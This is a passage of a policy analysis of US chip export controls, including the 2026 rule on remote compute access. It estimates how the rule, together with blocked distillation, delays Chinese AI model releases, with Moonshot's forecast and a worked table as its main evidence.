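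The figures for 2030 also bear on Huang's argument. If strict controls push China into building a strong chip industry, while bargaining keeps its industry weak, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under either policy. Before then, the gap would reach twelvefold under strict controls and sevenfold under bargaining.

Much therefore depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. The three commentators below disagree more about this than about the returns to compute. ICLE cites the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who doubts that the controls will work if major advances take ten years or more, because China will have its own chips by then. SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel similarly thought that the restrictions would help China win in the long term unless AI had a large effect sooner. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, which makes even a temporary lead valuable.

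### The rule on rented compute

The newest evidence comes from the American rule on remote access to restricted chips, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then, Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting these chips in other countries. BIS (2026) said the rule would make protections for remote access match those for physical shipments.

Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute, equal to about 760 H200s. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies both to single data centres and to the combined compute of linked ones, meaning those that share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. Because RL tolerates slower connections, a company could spread one run over many small sites, but it might still exceed the limit.

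The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States. Data centres already providing Chinese companies with large amounts of compute have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. That deadline was still months away in November, so most reports of damage from that month concern new projects that stopped or losses that companies expect.

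New projects stopped quickly. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that banks suspended loans for related projects. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to a summary by the news site AIAIAI.FYI (2026). SemiAnalysis also thought Chinese developers might train more at home and serve users from data centres abroad. That would make sense, because answering users is easier to spread over many sites than a pretraining run.

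The most specific forecast concerns Moonshot. People familiar with the matter told Reuters (carried by The Business Times) that the company usually releases a major model every six months, and expects to take twelve months or more if it loses all overseas computing. If each release takes a fixed amount of compute, doubling the interval implies that overseas data centres supply about half of Moonshot's compute.

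The delay would also accumulate, with the first release coming six months later than under the old schedule and the second twelve months later. The formula gives a steady delay because it assumes that a developer with fewer chips still adds to them at the same rate as its rival. If controls reduce both a company's current compute and its growth, the company falls further behind each year.

Other companies have given less precise warnings. Chan's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that Alibaba said the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad. Money was not the immediate obstacle, since Alibaba's quarterly capital spending had risen 60% from a year earlier, to 50.5 billion yuan. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent expected a delay to its next model, and that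 Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly before returning to its previous pace in 2028. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, blamed the chip controls for delays in Chinese model development.

Two outlets estimated the wider effect. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a possible gap of up to nine months between Chinese models and their competitors. The investor newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* described the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months. The two figures may come from the same reporting, so they shouldn't count as independent estimates. The implied increase of three to six months is close to the three months the formula gives for a doubling of the gap. This agreement is encouraging but proves little, because both numbers are forecasts.

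These reports are good evidence that Chinese companies still want more compute and expect to suffer without it, but weaker evidence of how much they would suffer. Moonshot's estimate was made public by anonymous sources and assumes a complete loss of overseas access, whereas the rule allows licences and the new limit doesn't cover smaller amounts of compute. Companies also have reason to overstate the likely damage if they hope for a softer rule, or to understate it if they need to reassure investors.

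### Separating chip shortages from blocked distillation

*AI: Reset to Zero* pointed out that American companies and the government moved in the same month against Chinese developers' use of smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, which is training on American models' answers. Reuters' source blamed the delays to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 on both better safeguards against distillation and the new limits on computing. No published data show what would have happened if only one of these had changed.

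Better timing of the measures would solve only part of the problem, because chips and copied reasoning can replace each other. A developer that can't copy another model's reasoning has to do more RL, so it needs more chips. Suppose a new model needs 100 units of RL compute, or 40 if the developer can start from copied reasoning. The developer has 10 units a month with overseas chips and 5 without them.

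| | With overseas chips | Without overseas chips |
|---|---|---|
| With copied reasoning | 4 months | 8 months |
| Without copied reasoning | 10 months | 20 months |

Losing the chips alone adds 4 months, losing the copied reasoning alone adds 6, and losing both adds 16. Losing the chips adds 10 months if the developer has already lost the copied reasoning, and losing the copied reasoning adds 12 if it has already lost the chips. Because each loss adds more time when the other has already happened, there is no single correct way to divide the 16 months between them.

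Moonshot's forecast is easier to interpret than Z.ai's delay because it concerns only the loss of overseas computing. But Moonshot had been one of the larger users of Claude's answers, and Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards by October. If Moonshot expected to get fewer of those answers, its forecast of twelve months or more already includes some of the effect of blocked distillation.
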